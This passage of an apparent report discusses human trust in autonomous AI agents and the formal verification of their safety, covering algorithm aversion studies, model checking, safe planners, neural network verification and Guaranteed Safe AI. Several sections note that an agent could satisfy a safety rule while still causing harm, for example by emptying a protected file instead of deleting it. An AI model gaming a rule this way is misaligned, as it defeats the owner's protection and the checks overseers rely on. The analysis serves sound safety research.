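Anthropic deliberately increased the autonomy that users grant Claude Code by default. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in a mode where software, not the user, reviews the agent's actions. Large corporate customers still had to opt in at first. Records from after that date are no longer a simple measure of trust, because a user who never opens the settings now grants more autonomy than one who did the same in July.

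### Evidence that would identify mistrust as a cause

The most convincing evidence would come from changing people's trust without changing the agent. Suppose a vendor's agent has passed an independent audit that few customers know about. The vendor could tell a randomly chosen half of its customers about the audit and compare the permissions each half grants over the next three months. Prices, integration and the quality of the agent would be the same for both halves, so any difference would have to come from what customers believed.

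Adding a safeguard would not isolate the effect of mistrust, as the audit experiment does. If the vendor gave half of its customers an archive from which they could recover deleted files, those customers might delegate more because they trusted the agent more or simply because a mistake would do less harm. Both experiments would still be useful to someone designing an agent.

The researchers should record permissions from the software itself and keep the default settings fixed. They would also need far more organisations than VentureBeat had. They would need about 560 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 32 to 40 per cent in the share that let an agent act alone, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They should include organisations that have been offered an agent and turned it down, since mistrust may be strongest among them.

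Without an experiment, researchers could run a weaker test using incidents. They could track the permissions the same companies give their agents before and after an incident is disclosed, and compare companies using the affected developer's agents with those using another developer's. If the first group cut permissions more sharply, and neither product changed in the meantime, mistrust would be the most likely reason. Companies that choose different suppliers may differ in other ways, so permissions should have followed similar trends in both groups before the disclosure.

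Showing that the mistrust harmed customers would also require measuring how well the agent performs on their own tasks, including how often it causes serious harm. A company loses nothing by refusing an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of destroying its records. If the audited agent proved safe enough for the work, and customers who heard about the audit delegated more and benefited, that would support Weld and Etzioni's argument. If those customers changed nothing, while another group delegated more as soon as someone connected the agent to their databases, then lack of integration was limiting use more than mistrust was.

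## Do people trust an agent more when its safety has been shown?

A safety guarantee can overcome mistrust only if it changes what people believe about an agent or how they use it. Experience with a machine changes both, and people tend to weigh its mistakes heavily. There is much less evidence about the effect of guarantees. The best-known experiments asked people to rely on statistical forecasts, not on agents that can take harmful actions such as deleting a file, and they did not test the effect of a proof or an audit.

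### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has achieved the operator's goals. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether people are using it that way. The owner of a disk-cleaning agent might trust it because it has cleaned her disk twenty times without losing anything, because she knows it checks for a tape copy before deleting a file, or because its makers designed it to protect her work.

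Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these grounds, but it can be fragile when it rests on only one. People also infer one from another, as when they guess that a machine's method is sound because its results are steady.

People can trust a machine before they have seen it perform. Operators who read a description of what a system was for began with high trust in its purpose. Muir, an early researcher on the subject, had expected trust in machines to develop as it does in couples, from predictability to dependability and finally to faith. A vendor's brochure could presumably have the same effect as the description, regardless of the product's quality.

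The four kinds of guarantee supply different information:

| Guarantee | Basis of trust it mainly supports | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in advance | Process | What the proof covers, and whether to believe whoever checked it |
| Enforced limit | Process, then performance once she has seen it work | Which actions the limit blocks |
| Tests and track record | Performance | How the agent did on tasks like hers |
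| Audit, insurance or liability | Purpose | Whether the institution is independent and will act |

Institutional backing fits this scheme only loosely. A vendor that must pay for damage has a reason to look after its customers' interests, which falls under purpose. But Lee and See also point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Most owners of a verified agent would have to trust its proof in the same way, because few people can read a proof and the rest rely on an expert to tell them it is sound.

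### Why a distrusted agent gets no chance to prove itself

People rarely use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop, in which trust affects use and use produces the evidence that changes trust.

The problem is worst with machines that act. An operator can ignore a display that highlights possible targets and still notice whether it was right. But if she controls a pump by hand, she can't see how well the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust does not fully recover when a controller's reliability improves. Maes's mail agent avoided this problem by making suggestions while its user still did the work.

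In the laboratory, the effect of a fault on trust is greatest immediately and then fades roughly exponentially. If a fault lowers trust by *d*, the drop that remains after time *t* is

*d* × e^(−*t* ÷ *τ*)

where *τ* measures how slowly the person's trust adjusts. Suppose a fault takes 30 points off an owner's trust, on a scale of 100, and *τ* is five runs. After five good runs she is still 11 points down, and after ten she is 4 points down. A model of this type explained between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance on automation. But the owner has to see those good runs. If she switches the agent off after the fault, her trust may stay where it fell.

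Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow. An operator who is slightly more inclined to trust a controller switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more, while one who chooses manual control never learns how well it would have worked. A guarantee could be most valuable at the start, because it might lead a cautious owner to try an agent whose later performance would justify her trust.

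The loop can also make people trust a machine too much. People monitor a machine less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing even though the machine occasionally fails.

### What happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants in all. Participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done, or ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in most studies their own. In four of the studies, the researchers showed some participants the model's forecasts alongside the true results before they chose, and showed others the human's, both, or neither.

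The model did better in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90 to 97 per cent more in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 had seen the model beat the human. They too were less likely to bet on the model, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons (p = 0.11).

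Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results, and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in the human fell significantly after participants saw the human err in only one of the four studies.

Most participants who had seen no results chose the model, though they knew little about it except that "thoughtful analysts" had built it from data on past cases. A track record can put people off a model even when it is better than the alternative's, so showing one may not win their trust.

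However, the model's record looked poor. In the first study, each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1, and the model's ten forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the human's. The model was the better forecaster, but it still missed the target about 82 per cent of the time, and the people judging it saw those misses. An agent that destroys a file once in a thousand runs would look perfect to most of its users. The experiments are good evidence of how people react to frequent, visible errors, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to the risk of a rare disaster.

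*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use a model when they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 participants learned that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

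People were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 per cent chose to use the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. That rose to 71 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. Those who could make adjustments forecast more accurately because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

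If the result carries over to agents, letting owners intervene might increase acceptance as much as a formal guarantee would, though these experiments did not compare the two. But an approval button could also make people comfortable with an agent even if they hardly ever used it to stop anything. This is a realistic worry, since users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its requests. A veto could still do more than a two-percentile adjustment, because an owner who checks a request before approving it can prevent the loss of a file.

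### Some people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and forecasting the popularity of songs.

Experiments on advice commonly measure how far people move towards it:

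weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 140 has given it a weight of 0.4.

The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the advice less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Skilled operators may therefore be harder to persuade than novices.

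The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In both sets of experiments, people were fairly willing to rely on an algorithm if they had not seen it make mistakes, but less willing when the alternative was their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that participants bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's judgement, although they warned that this comparison was between separate studies.

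*In Praise of Computation*, a study of choices in a range of settings, comes closer than the forecasting experiments to testing the effect of an assurance. It reports that people were about equally divided between a human decision-maker and an algorithm. When they learned something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not.

According to *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, consumers often preferred to have an algorithm decide, and their choice depended more on the relative costs and benefits to them than on relative accuracy. They also tended to stay with the default option. A vendor might therefore gain more users by cutting its price or making its agent the default than by publishing better test results.

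*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from studies of more than 119,000 people. It found that acceptance of AI depended significantly on its capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seemed. Acceptance is not the same as trust. Seeming human does not make an agent safer, so if it makes people more willing to use one, designers can gain users without giving them a better reason to rely on it.

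### Fighter pilots and a system that takes the controls

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is closer to an autonomous agent because it takes physical action. It compares a fighter's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Pilots had reason to be cautious, because a needless manoeuvre at low altitude could disrupt a mission or endanger them.

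Joseph Lyons and colleagues studied test pilots' acceptance of the system and found that trust depended partly on whether it avoided needless interventions. The pilots also wanted its escape manoeuvre to resemble what they would have flown themselves, and they valued training that demonstrated its reliability. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots based their trust on both performance and process, and they could observe both in the air.

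The case supports the idea that demonstrating safety can win demanding users' trust, but it has no comparison group of pilots who received the system without a demonstration. Test pilots also understand aircraft far better than most people understand their software. The trade-off is unusually favourable too, because the system is meant to act when the pilot would otherwise probably die.

### Do proofs fail to produce trust?

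Salehi Fathabadi claims in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that mathematical assurances of a robot's safety "consistently fail to translate into human trust" because only specialists can understand the proofs. A train operator who can't see why a verified control system makes its decisions may override it and lose some of the safety it was meant to provide.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits Lee and See's account of process, in which operators tend to trust a machine whose methods they can understand. The evidence for the word "consistently" is weak. *The Trust-Safety Divide* is a position paper and reports no experiment. It cites surveys in which 44 per cent of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI and 91 per cent of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely. Neither figure concerns people who knew that a particular system had been verified. The paper also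 mentions formally verified medical robots that clinicians were slow to accept, but names no robot and gives no figures. The train operator is a hypothetical example.

In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) warns of "certification theatre", in which a system meets formal requirements while the people it affects still lack understanding, control or anyone to hold accountable. The paper proposes involving those people in deciding what to verify, but acknowledges that this is a vision without empirical validation.

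Both papers propose extending verification to trust itself. The first sketches a rule that counts an action as trustworthy if it is safe, predictable and explainable to the particular user. The second proposes checking whether trust adapts properly to evidence, falling after failures and recovering after good performance. This is a better target than high trust, since trust should fall when an agent gets worse. But such a proof would apply to a model of how users adjust their trust, and someone would still have to show that real users behave like the model.

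A proof may affect people who do not understand it. Airline passengers board without reading the engineering analyses behind an aircraft's certificate, perhaps because they trust the regulator or the industry's record, or simply out of habit. To separate these explanations for agents, an experimenter would have to offer people the same agent with and without news of a proof, and vary who vouched for it. Without such a comparison, it is premature to conclude either that proofs produce trust or that they never do.

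### What an agent can show its user

*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) distinguishes hard assurances, which are structured evidence that a system meets its design specification, from soft assurances, which are meant to affect a user's trust and behaviour. Hard assurances are useful for certification, but users often can't relate to them. The paper surveys soft assurances, which it calls algorithmic assurances when designers program them into the agent.

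These assurances range from parts of how the agent does its job to displays that don't affect its performance. For example, a disk agent could choose which files to delete by a simple rule its owner can follow, or it could show a summary stating that 1,000 of the files it proposes to delete have backups and 30 do not.

A good assurance can also lower trust. For example, a warning that the agent cannot read the backup records today should make its owner more careful. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore want designers to aim for appropriate behaviour rather than higher ratings of trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people reported more trust after feedback about a system's performance but did not behave accordingly, so a vendor relying on a questionnaire would have judged the feedback a success.

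According to Israelsen and Ahmed, the user mainly needs to know whether the agent can do the task within her goals and constraints. Having it explain everything it does would defeat the purpose of delegation. For the disk agent, a list of unprotected files is probably more useful than a description of its search algorithm.

The weakness of soft assurances is that a programmer can make an agent display a calming message whether or not anything supports it. The survey's title illustrates this by quoting HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as it tries to reassure an astronaut. A soft assurance therefore needs hard evidence behind it. The summary of backups, for example, is useful only if the agent has checked them.

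### Trust between agents

Behaviour is easier to measure if agents must pay to check. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) applied this idea to language models in a survival game. Four agents each know one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, or volunteer a complete password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth.

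Chen compared how often each model checked with and without memory of earlier games. When the partner was always right, memory reduced checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent in four of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, at 6.2 and 5.7. It did worst in every scenario where the partner made mistakes, and nearly all its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

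Trust in this sense recovered more slowly than it formed. Two failures close together also kept suspicion high for much longer than two failures far apart.

Some of this resembles human behaviour, but no people took part, so it is not evidence about how people respond to agents. Chen uses "trust" to mean reduced checking based on a partner's record and makes no claim about what the models believe or about trust in its fuller human sense. The rewards were also specific to this game. Constant checking might have been the best policy in a game where hesitation carried no penalty and a single mistake ended the game. Because the partner came with no guarantee, the study cannot show how one would have changed the amount of checking, even among models.

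Researchers could still borrow the method by giving people an agent and a small budget, charging them for each action they inspect, and telling only some of them about a guarantee. Comparing how many checks each group buys would show how many checks the guarantee replaces, which is more informative than asking people how much they trust the agent.

### When an assurance produces too much trust

Making fewer checks is sensible only for the actions the guarantee covers, but people may also make fewer checks on other actions. Someone who judges a system as a whole, rather than function by function, might hear that an agent "has been verified" and relax about everything it does, although the proof covered only deletion.

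People often rely on agents without any guarantee, like the developers who approved actions without close review. An assurance may therefore add to trust that is already too high. But a disposition to trust machines is a poor guide to who will overlook their mistakes. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19 per cent.

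People also need different evidence when they stop checking an agent's work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no data of its own, gives the example of a software fix written by an agent. A developer who reads the fix before accepting it mainly needs to know whether it is correct and suits the surrounding code. If the agent installs the fix without review, the developer also needs to know how much damage a mistake could do and whether the agent behaves consistently, because an error may go unnoticed until the software fails.

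An accurate guarantee can leave an agent's owner worse off. Suppose the disk agent destroys irreplaceable work in 15 of every 10,000 runs, 10 times by deleting it and 5 times by replacing it with a corrupt compressed copy. Its owner checks every action and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, so her remaining risk is 1.5 in 10,000. She then learns of a sound proof that the agent can no longer delete anything irreplaceable, and she stops checking altogether. She now catches none of the corrupt copies, so her risk rises to 5 in 10,000, more than three times what it was. If she had kept checking the compressed files, her risk would have fallen to 0.5 in 10,000.

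## What can be proved about an agent before it acts?

A proof about an agent covers every run that the proof's assumptions allow, including runs so rare that years of use might never produce one. It could therefore help an owner who needs the chance of losing her files to stay below 1 in 2,500. But the proof is about a model of the agent and its surroundings, and the model may leave out whatever goes wrong. Researchers have proved useful properties of simple planning agents, agents that alter their own plans, and modest neural networks, but nothing comparable about the general behaviour of the large language models that run today's agents.

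### Searching every state an agent can reach

Logicians write

*S* ⊨ *P*

for "*S* satisfies *P*". Here *S* is a model of the agent and *P* is a property, such as never deleting a file that has no copy. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, applies this to an agent's plan. The plan satisfies the property if the property holds for every sequence of actions the plan allows, so a single bad sequence is enough to make the claim false.

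Model checking automatically determines whether a finite-state model of an agent can violate a given property. The checker starts from each initial state, follows every possible action to the next state, and continues until it finds no new states. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of actions that led there, called a counterexample.

With a single file, the disk-cleaning agent has four possible states, since the file is either on disk or not and either on tape or not. The file starts on disk only, and the forbidden state is the one where it is in neither place. If the plan lets the agent copy the file at any time but delete it from disk only once a tape copy exists, the checker finds three reachable states: disk only, disk and tape, and tape only. The forbidden state is not among them, so the property holds. If the programmer forgets the condition on deletion, the checker reaches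 the forbidden state in one step and returns "delete" as the counterexample.

Gordon cites a less trivial success, in which a model checker found an error in a system designed to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The error would have made the system amplify vibrations instead of damping them.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of files. Two files have 4 × 4 = 16 states, and *n* files have 4ⁿ. Thirty files have more than 10¹⁸, and a checker that examined a billion states a second would need about 36 years to get through them. Adding agents multiplies the states in the same way.

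Engineers can often avoid listing the states. According to Gordon, researchers in 1994 checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states, about as many as 200 files would produce. But she adds that many of these techniques work only for certain kinds of system and few are fully automatic. For the disk agent, a simple argument may be enough. If each command affects one file and treats all files alike, a proof for one file holds for all of them. The argument fails when files interact, for example if a full tape makes the agent overwrite an old copy to store a new one.

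### A planner that tests each action against a rule

Weld and Etzioni designed a planner that would produce only safe plans, rather than checking plans after they were finished. They considered giving the agent a numerical ranking of outcomes, but the agent might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best. Proving each action harmless in a general logic of time would also have taken too much computation. They therefore restricted what rules could express so that a planner could test them quickly.

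Their main type of rule is called dont-disturb. To protect files that have no backup, the owner writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

where ∨ means "or" and *f* stands for any file. Each file must either be on tape or still exist.

Let *W*₀ be a description of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ a description after the agent's *j*-th action. Let *C* be the condition inside the brackets, and *Cθ* the same condition applied to a particular object, such as a file called paper.tex. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every object and every *j* from 1 to *n*,

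if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*.

Whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action, but the agent does not have to fix anything that already failed it. If its rule is to keep a user's files private and one of them is already public, it can leave that file public. An agent that does nothing therefore breaks none of these rules, so any set of them is consistent. Rules that required a condition to hold regardless of the starting state could contradict each other, and no general procedure can always detect whether they do.

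The rule for files protects less than the owner might think. The agent could empty paper.tex without deleting it, which would free disk space and obey the rule but destroy the paper. The rule also does not cover a chapter the owner saves after the agent starts, because that file met neither half of the condition in *W*₀. Even a correct proof that the agent obeys the rule would not reveal these problems, because they are in the rule itself.

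The planner applies the rule with what Weld and Etzioni call a violation test. Before adding an action to the plan, it works out when each of the action's effects would break the rule. If the effect is "not *P*" and the rule protects "*P* or *Q*", the effect breaks the rule when *Q* is false. The Unix command "rm paper.tex" deletes paper.tex, so it breaks the rule if the file is not on tape. Unless the test rules out a conflict, the planner must use one of four repairs.

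| Repair | When the planner can use it | What it means for paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file exists |
| Confront | The action has the effect only in some circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Unavailable, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the action does not break the rule | Copy the paper to tape, then delete it |
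| Refuse | Always | Leave out the deletion and look for another way to free space |

Confronting would work for a clean-up command that deletes only the contents of a temporary folder, because the agent could move the paper out first. With the ordinary delete command, the agent has to archive the paper or leave it alone.

Each test is quick, taking time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the number of terms in the rule. Finding a safe plan can still take a long time. Ruling out actions sometimes shortens the search, but it can also make the search much longer or even endless.

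Weld and Etzioni's weaker rule, restore, applies only when the plan ends. It also gives way to the user's goal, *G*:

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*

where ¬ means "not". With the rule restore(compressed(*f*)), an agent may uncompress old mail to search it, provided that it compresses the mail again afterwards. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This does not always work, because the planner may choose an action whose mess nothing can undo when another action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this in the cases they studied, where most actions were reversible.

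Using restore to protect irreplaceable papers would be a mistake, because the agent could delete a paper and write it back at the end, and a power cut in between would destroy it.

The planner's guarantee also depends on Weld and Etzioni's assumptions that the agent has complete knowledge, that nothing else changes the system, and that actions have predictable effects. On a real computer, the tape record may list a copy that someone has since erased. Another program may overwrite the copy just before the agent deletes the original, or the copying command may report success after writing an unreadable file. In each case the owner loses her paper even though the planner reasoned correctly from the information it had.

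Someone also has to list every effect of every action in advance, which is manageable for a few dozen Unix commands but hardly possible for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

### Agents that change their own plans

A proof about a plan may no longer hold once the agent alters the plan. Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up Weld and Etzioni's call for safe agents with this problem in mind. She wanted engineers to verify an agent before deploying it, and the agent to quickly recheck itself whenever it learned something.

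She represented each plan as a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with conditions for moving from one to another. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's plans, an automaton can run indefinitely.

Her example is a planetary mission with three agents. A far rover collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover. The intermediary receives them and takes them to a lander, which can receive deliveries, transmit data to Earth or pause. Gordon wanted two properties:

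- The intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting: □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit).
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives: □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive).

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so together they have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combined states. Gordon thought most readers would find it difficult or impossible to tell from the diagrams whether the plans satisfied either property. Her model checker confirmed that they satisfied both.

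Now suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged, and the lander responds by deleting the transmit action from its plan. It does not need to check the plan again, because every sequence of actions the new plan allows was also possible under the old one, and the properties held for all of those. The same is true if an agent narrows the conditions under which it moves from one state to another. Gordon found that these changes preserve every property, even when several agents learn independently.

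An agent that deletes enough of its actions will obey every prohibition but do nothing useful. To do more, it usually has to add actions or widen conditions, which can open a path to a forbidden state. Some changes that cannot break a prohibition when an agent works alone can break it when several agents work together, because a slightly wider condition in one agent's plan may create a new route through the combined plan.

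For the riskier changes, Gordon developed ways to recheck only what the change could affect. If the lander changes what it does in one state, the checker can start from the joint states that include that state and skip the rest of the plan. One of her methods was up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch.

That figure is the best case for one method, and it depends on starting with a correct plan and making one small change at a time. Some of the faster methods also raise false alarms, so an agent using them will sometimes reject a safe improvement. More importantly, the approach needs a plan whose parts correspond to recognisable actions. Retraining a language model may change billions of numbers at once, and no single number corresponds to an action such as deleting a file.

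### Proving that an agent chooses rightly given its beliefs

Some agents, called belief-desire-intention agents, keep an explicit record of what they take to be true. A belief is an entry in this record, such as "paper.tex is on tape", a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. These terms describe parts of the program and do not imply that it has a mind.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) divided an autonomous system into a decision-making agent and the sensors and controllers around it. They then model-checked the agent's own program. The checker considered the different combinations of information that the agent might receive, so they did not try to model the physical world in detail.

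For the disk agent, such a proof might establish that

whenever the agent deletes *f*, it believes that *f* is on tape.

This is weaker than Weld and Etzioni's rule, which requires *f* to actually be on tape. If the tape record is wrong, the agent can delete the only copy of a thesis without contradicting the proof. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues accepted this limit because nobody can prove that an agent's information about the physical world will always be accurate. They aimed to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be wrong.

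People often judge each other this way. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because a laboratory mislabelled a sample, we don't usually blame the doctor. Engineers can also use the division to identify which parts they can prove correct and which they have to test.

But the owner of the files cares about the result. Suppose the tape record is wrong about 1 file in 10,000, the errors are independent, and the agent deletes 100 files in each run. About 1 run in 100 will destroy a file that has no copy, even though the agent's decisions are provably correct. If each loss cost $50,000, the expected loss would be about $500 per run, which is 25 times what the owner could sensibly accept for a job worth $20.

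### How large a neural network can be verified

The agents in the previous examples follow rules that a person can read. A neural network instead computes its output from many numbers, called weights, learned in training. To verify a network, researchers prove that its output has a given property for every input in a specified range.

The property they most often study is local robustness. For an image classifier, it requires that the network give a picture *x* the same label after any small change to its pixels:

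if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*, then label(*x*′) = label(*x*).

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 300-unit neural networks for an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property is that the network does not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far enough away. Such proofs are difficult because each unit has two modes, passing on a positive input unchanged or replacing a negative one with zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Later tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the output for many inputs at once, and divide the inputs into smaller groups only when the bounds are too loose.

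How large a network researchers could verify in 2025 or 2026 depends on the property, because a narrow property of a big network can be easier to prove than a broad property of a small one. The test problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, give a rough idea of the sizes involved. They have ranged from those aircraft networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, for which competitors have to prove only that small changes to particular pictures do not alter the label. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16.

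The properties to be proved also differ, and this matters even more than the difference in size. A robustness proof covers slight variations on one picture and does not establish that the original label was right. An owner who delegates work to a language model wants to know that it will not destroy anything valuable, whatever she asks it to do and whatever is on her disk.

One way to reduce the work is to look for a certificate, which is a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a research thesis from May 2026, suggests that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and calls certificates a promising alternative. An example is a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

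- *B* is zero or less at the start.
- *B* is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
- No step takes *B* from zero or less to above zero.

If all three hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. For the disk agent, *B* could be the number of files that existed at the start and are now on neither disk nor tape. *B* starts at zero, so a checker only has to show that no permitted command can raise it. The checker can do this one command at a time, without going through all 4ⁿ states.

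For a complicated system, nobody may be able to write down a suitable *B*, but a neural network can be trained to propose one. A small, trusted program then checks the proposal, so nobody has to trust the network. The method can fail to find a certificate for a safe system, and an accepted certificate is only as reliable as the checker's model of the power grid or the disk.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

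Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to extend this approach to powerful, general systems. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
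- A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the disk agent, the world model would describe what each command does to the files and the tape, including how often copying fails. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per run of losing an irreplaceable file. The verifier would check the agent's plan and either certify that it stays within this limit or reject it.

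The guarantee can be a proof that nothing goes wrong, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or in some cases an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a developer who stops checking after a finite time knows how much remains unchecked.

The verifier can check what the AI produces without explaining the AI itself, which can be far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A short program can confirm that every move is legal without explaining why a strong player chose it.

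One argument for theory draws on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade as they came to understand structures better. But better materials and inspections presumably helped too, and structural calculations depend on tests of steel and concrete. The comparison is a good argument for adding theory to testing, but weak evidence that formal proof is necessary.

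### Objections to the proposal

Harm is hard to define. Whether advice harms someone can depend on almost anything about their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require the AI never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Replacing harm with a simpler criterion is also risky, because a capable system may satisfy the criterion while still causing the harm. For example, an agent forbidden to delete a file might empty it instead.

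Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a definition of what the AI should do, so the difficulty is not special to theirs. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Their third reply is that many useful properties are easy to state, for example that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. This reply seems the strongest, but it supports a collection of narrow guarantees and does not show how to specify safe conduct for an assistant that can take on any task.

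The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty in the calculation. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, then a plan that provably meets its specification for *n* steps should do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *ε* at 1 in 10,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, this comes to about 90 per cent. Reducing the risk to the disk owner's 1 in 2,500 would require a model that is wrong at no more than about 1 step in 2.5 million. The formula counts every model error as harmful, though many would do no harm. Even so, it shows how accurate a model must be before a proof about a long task is worth much.

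When people's behaviour is too complicated to predict, the developer can include a range of possible actions in the world model and require the plan to be safe for all of them. The wider the range, the more often the verifier will reject a useful plan. The developer can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup if events contradict the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more boldly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. An AI pursuing one outcome needs to predict only the results of its own plan, and it can correct mistakes as it goes. A verifier may need a much better model, because it has to rule out every harmful outcome before the plan begins. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about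 the world, and that a world model at least lets others see and challenge those assumptions.

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far too large for current methods to verify directly. The alternatives are to verify their outputs or to replace parts of the system with conventional software that a verifier can check. Verifying outputs works well for a program or a timetable, which can be examined in full before anyone uses it. It works less well when an agent takes thousands of small steps, each chosen in response to the last, because the verifier must then also predict the agent's environment.

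Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular agent's behaviour has the property.

But the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program, so someone could still prove that a particular agent never deletes an unprotected file. A verifier can accept the programs it is able to prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are safe. Developers can make verification easier by writing agents in a restricted form, as Weld and Etzioni did with their rules, or by supplying the proof themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, however hard it was to find. The theorem is therefore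 the least serious of these objections for an engineer who can choose how to build the agent. A faulty specification or world model is more dangerous, because the verifier will then approve a harmful plan.

### From guarding AI to checking what it makes

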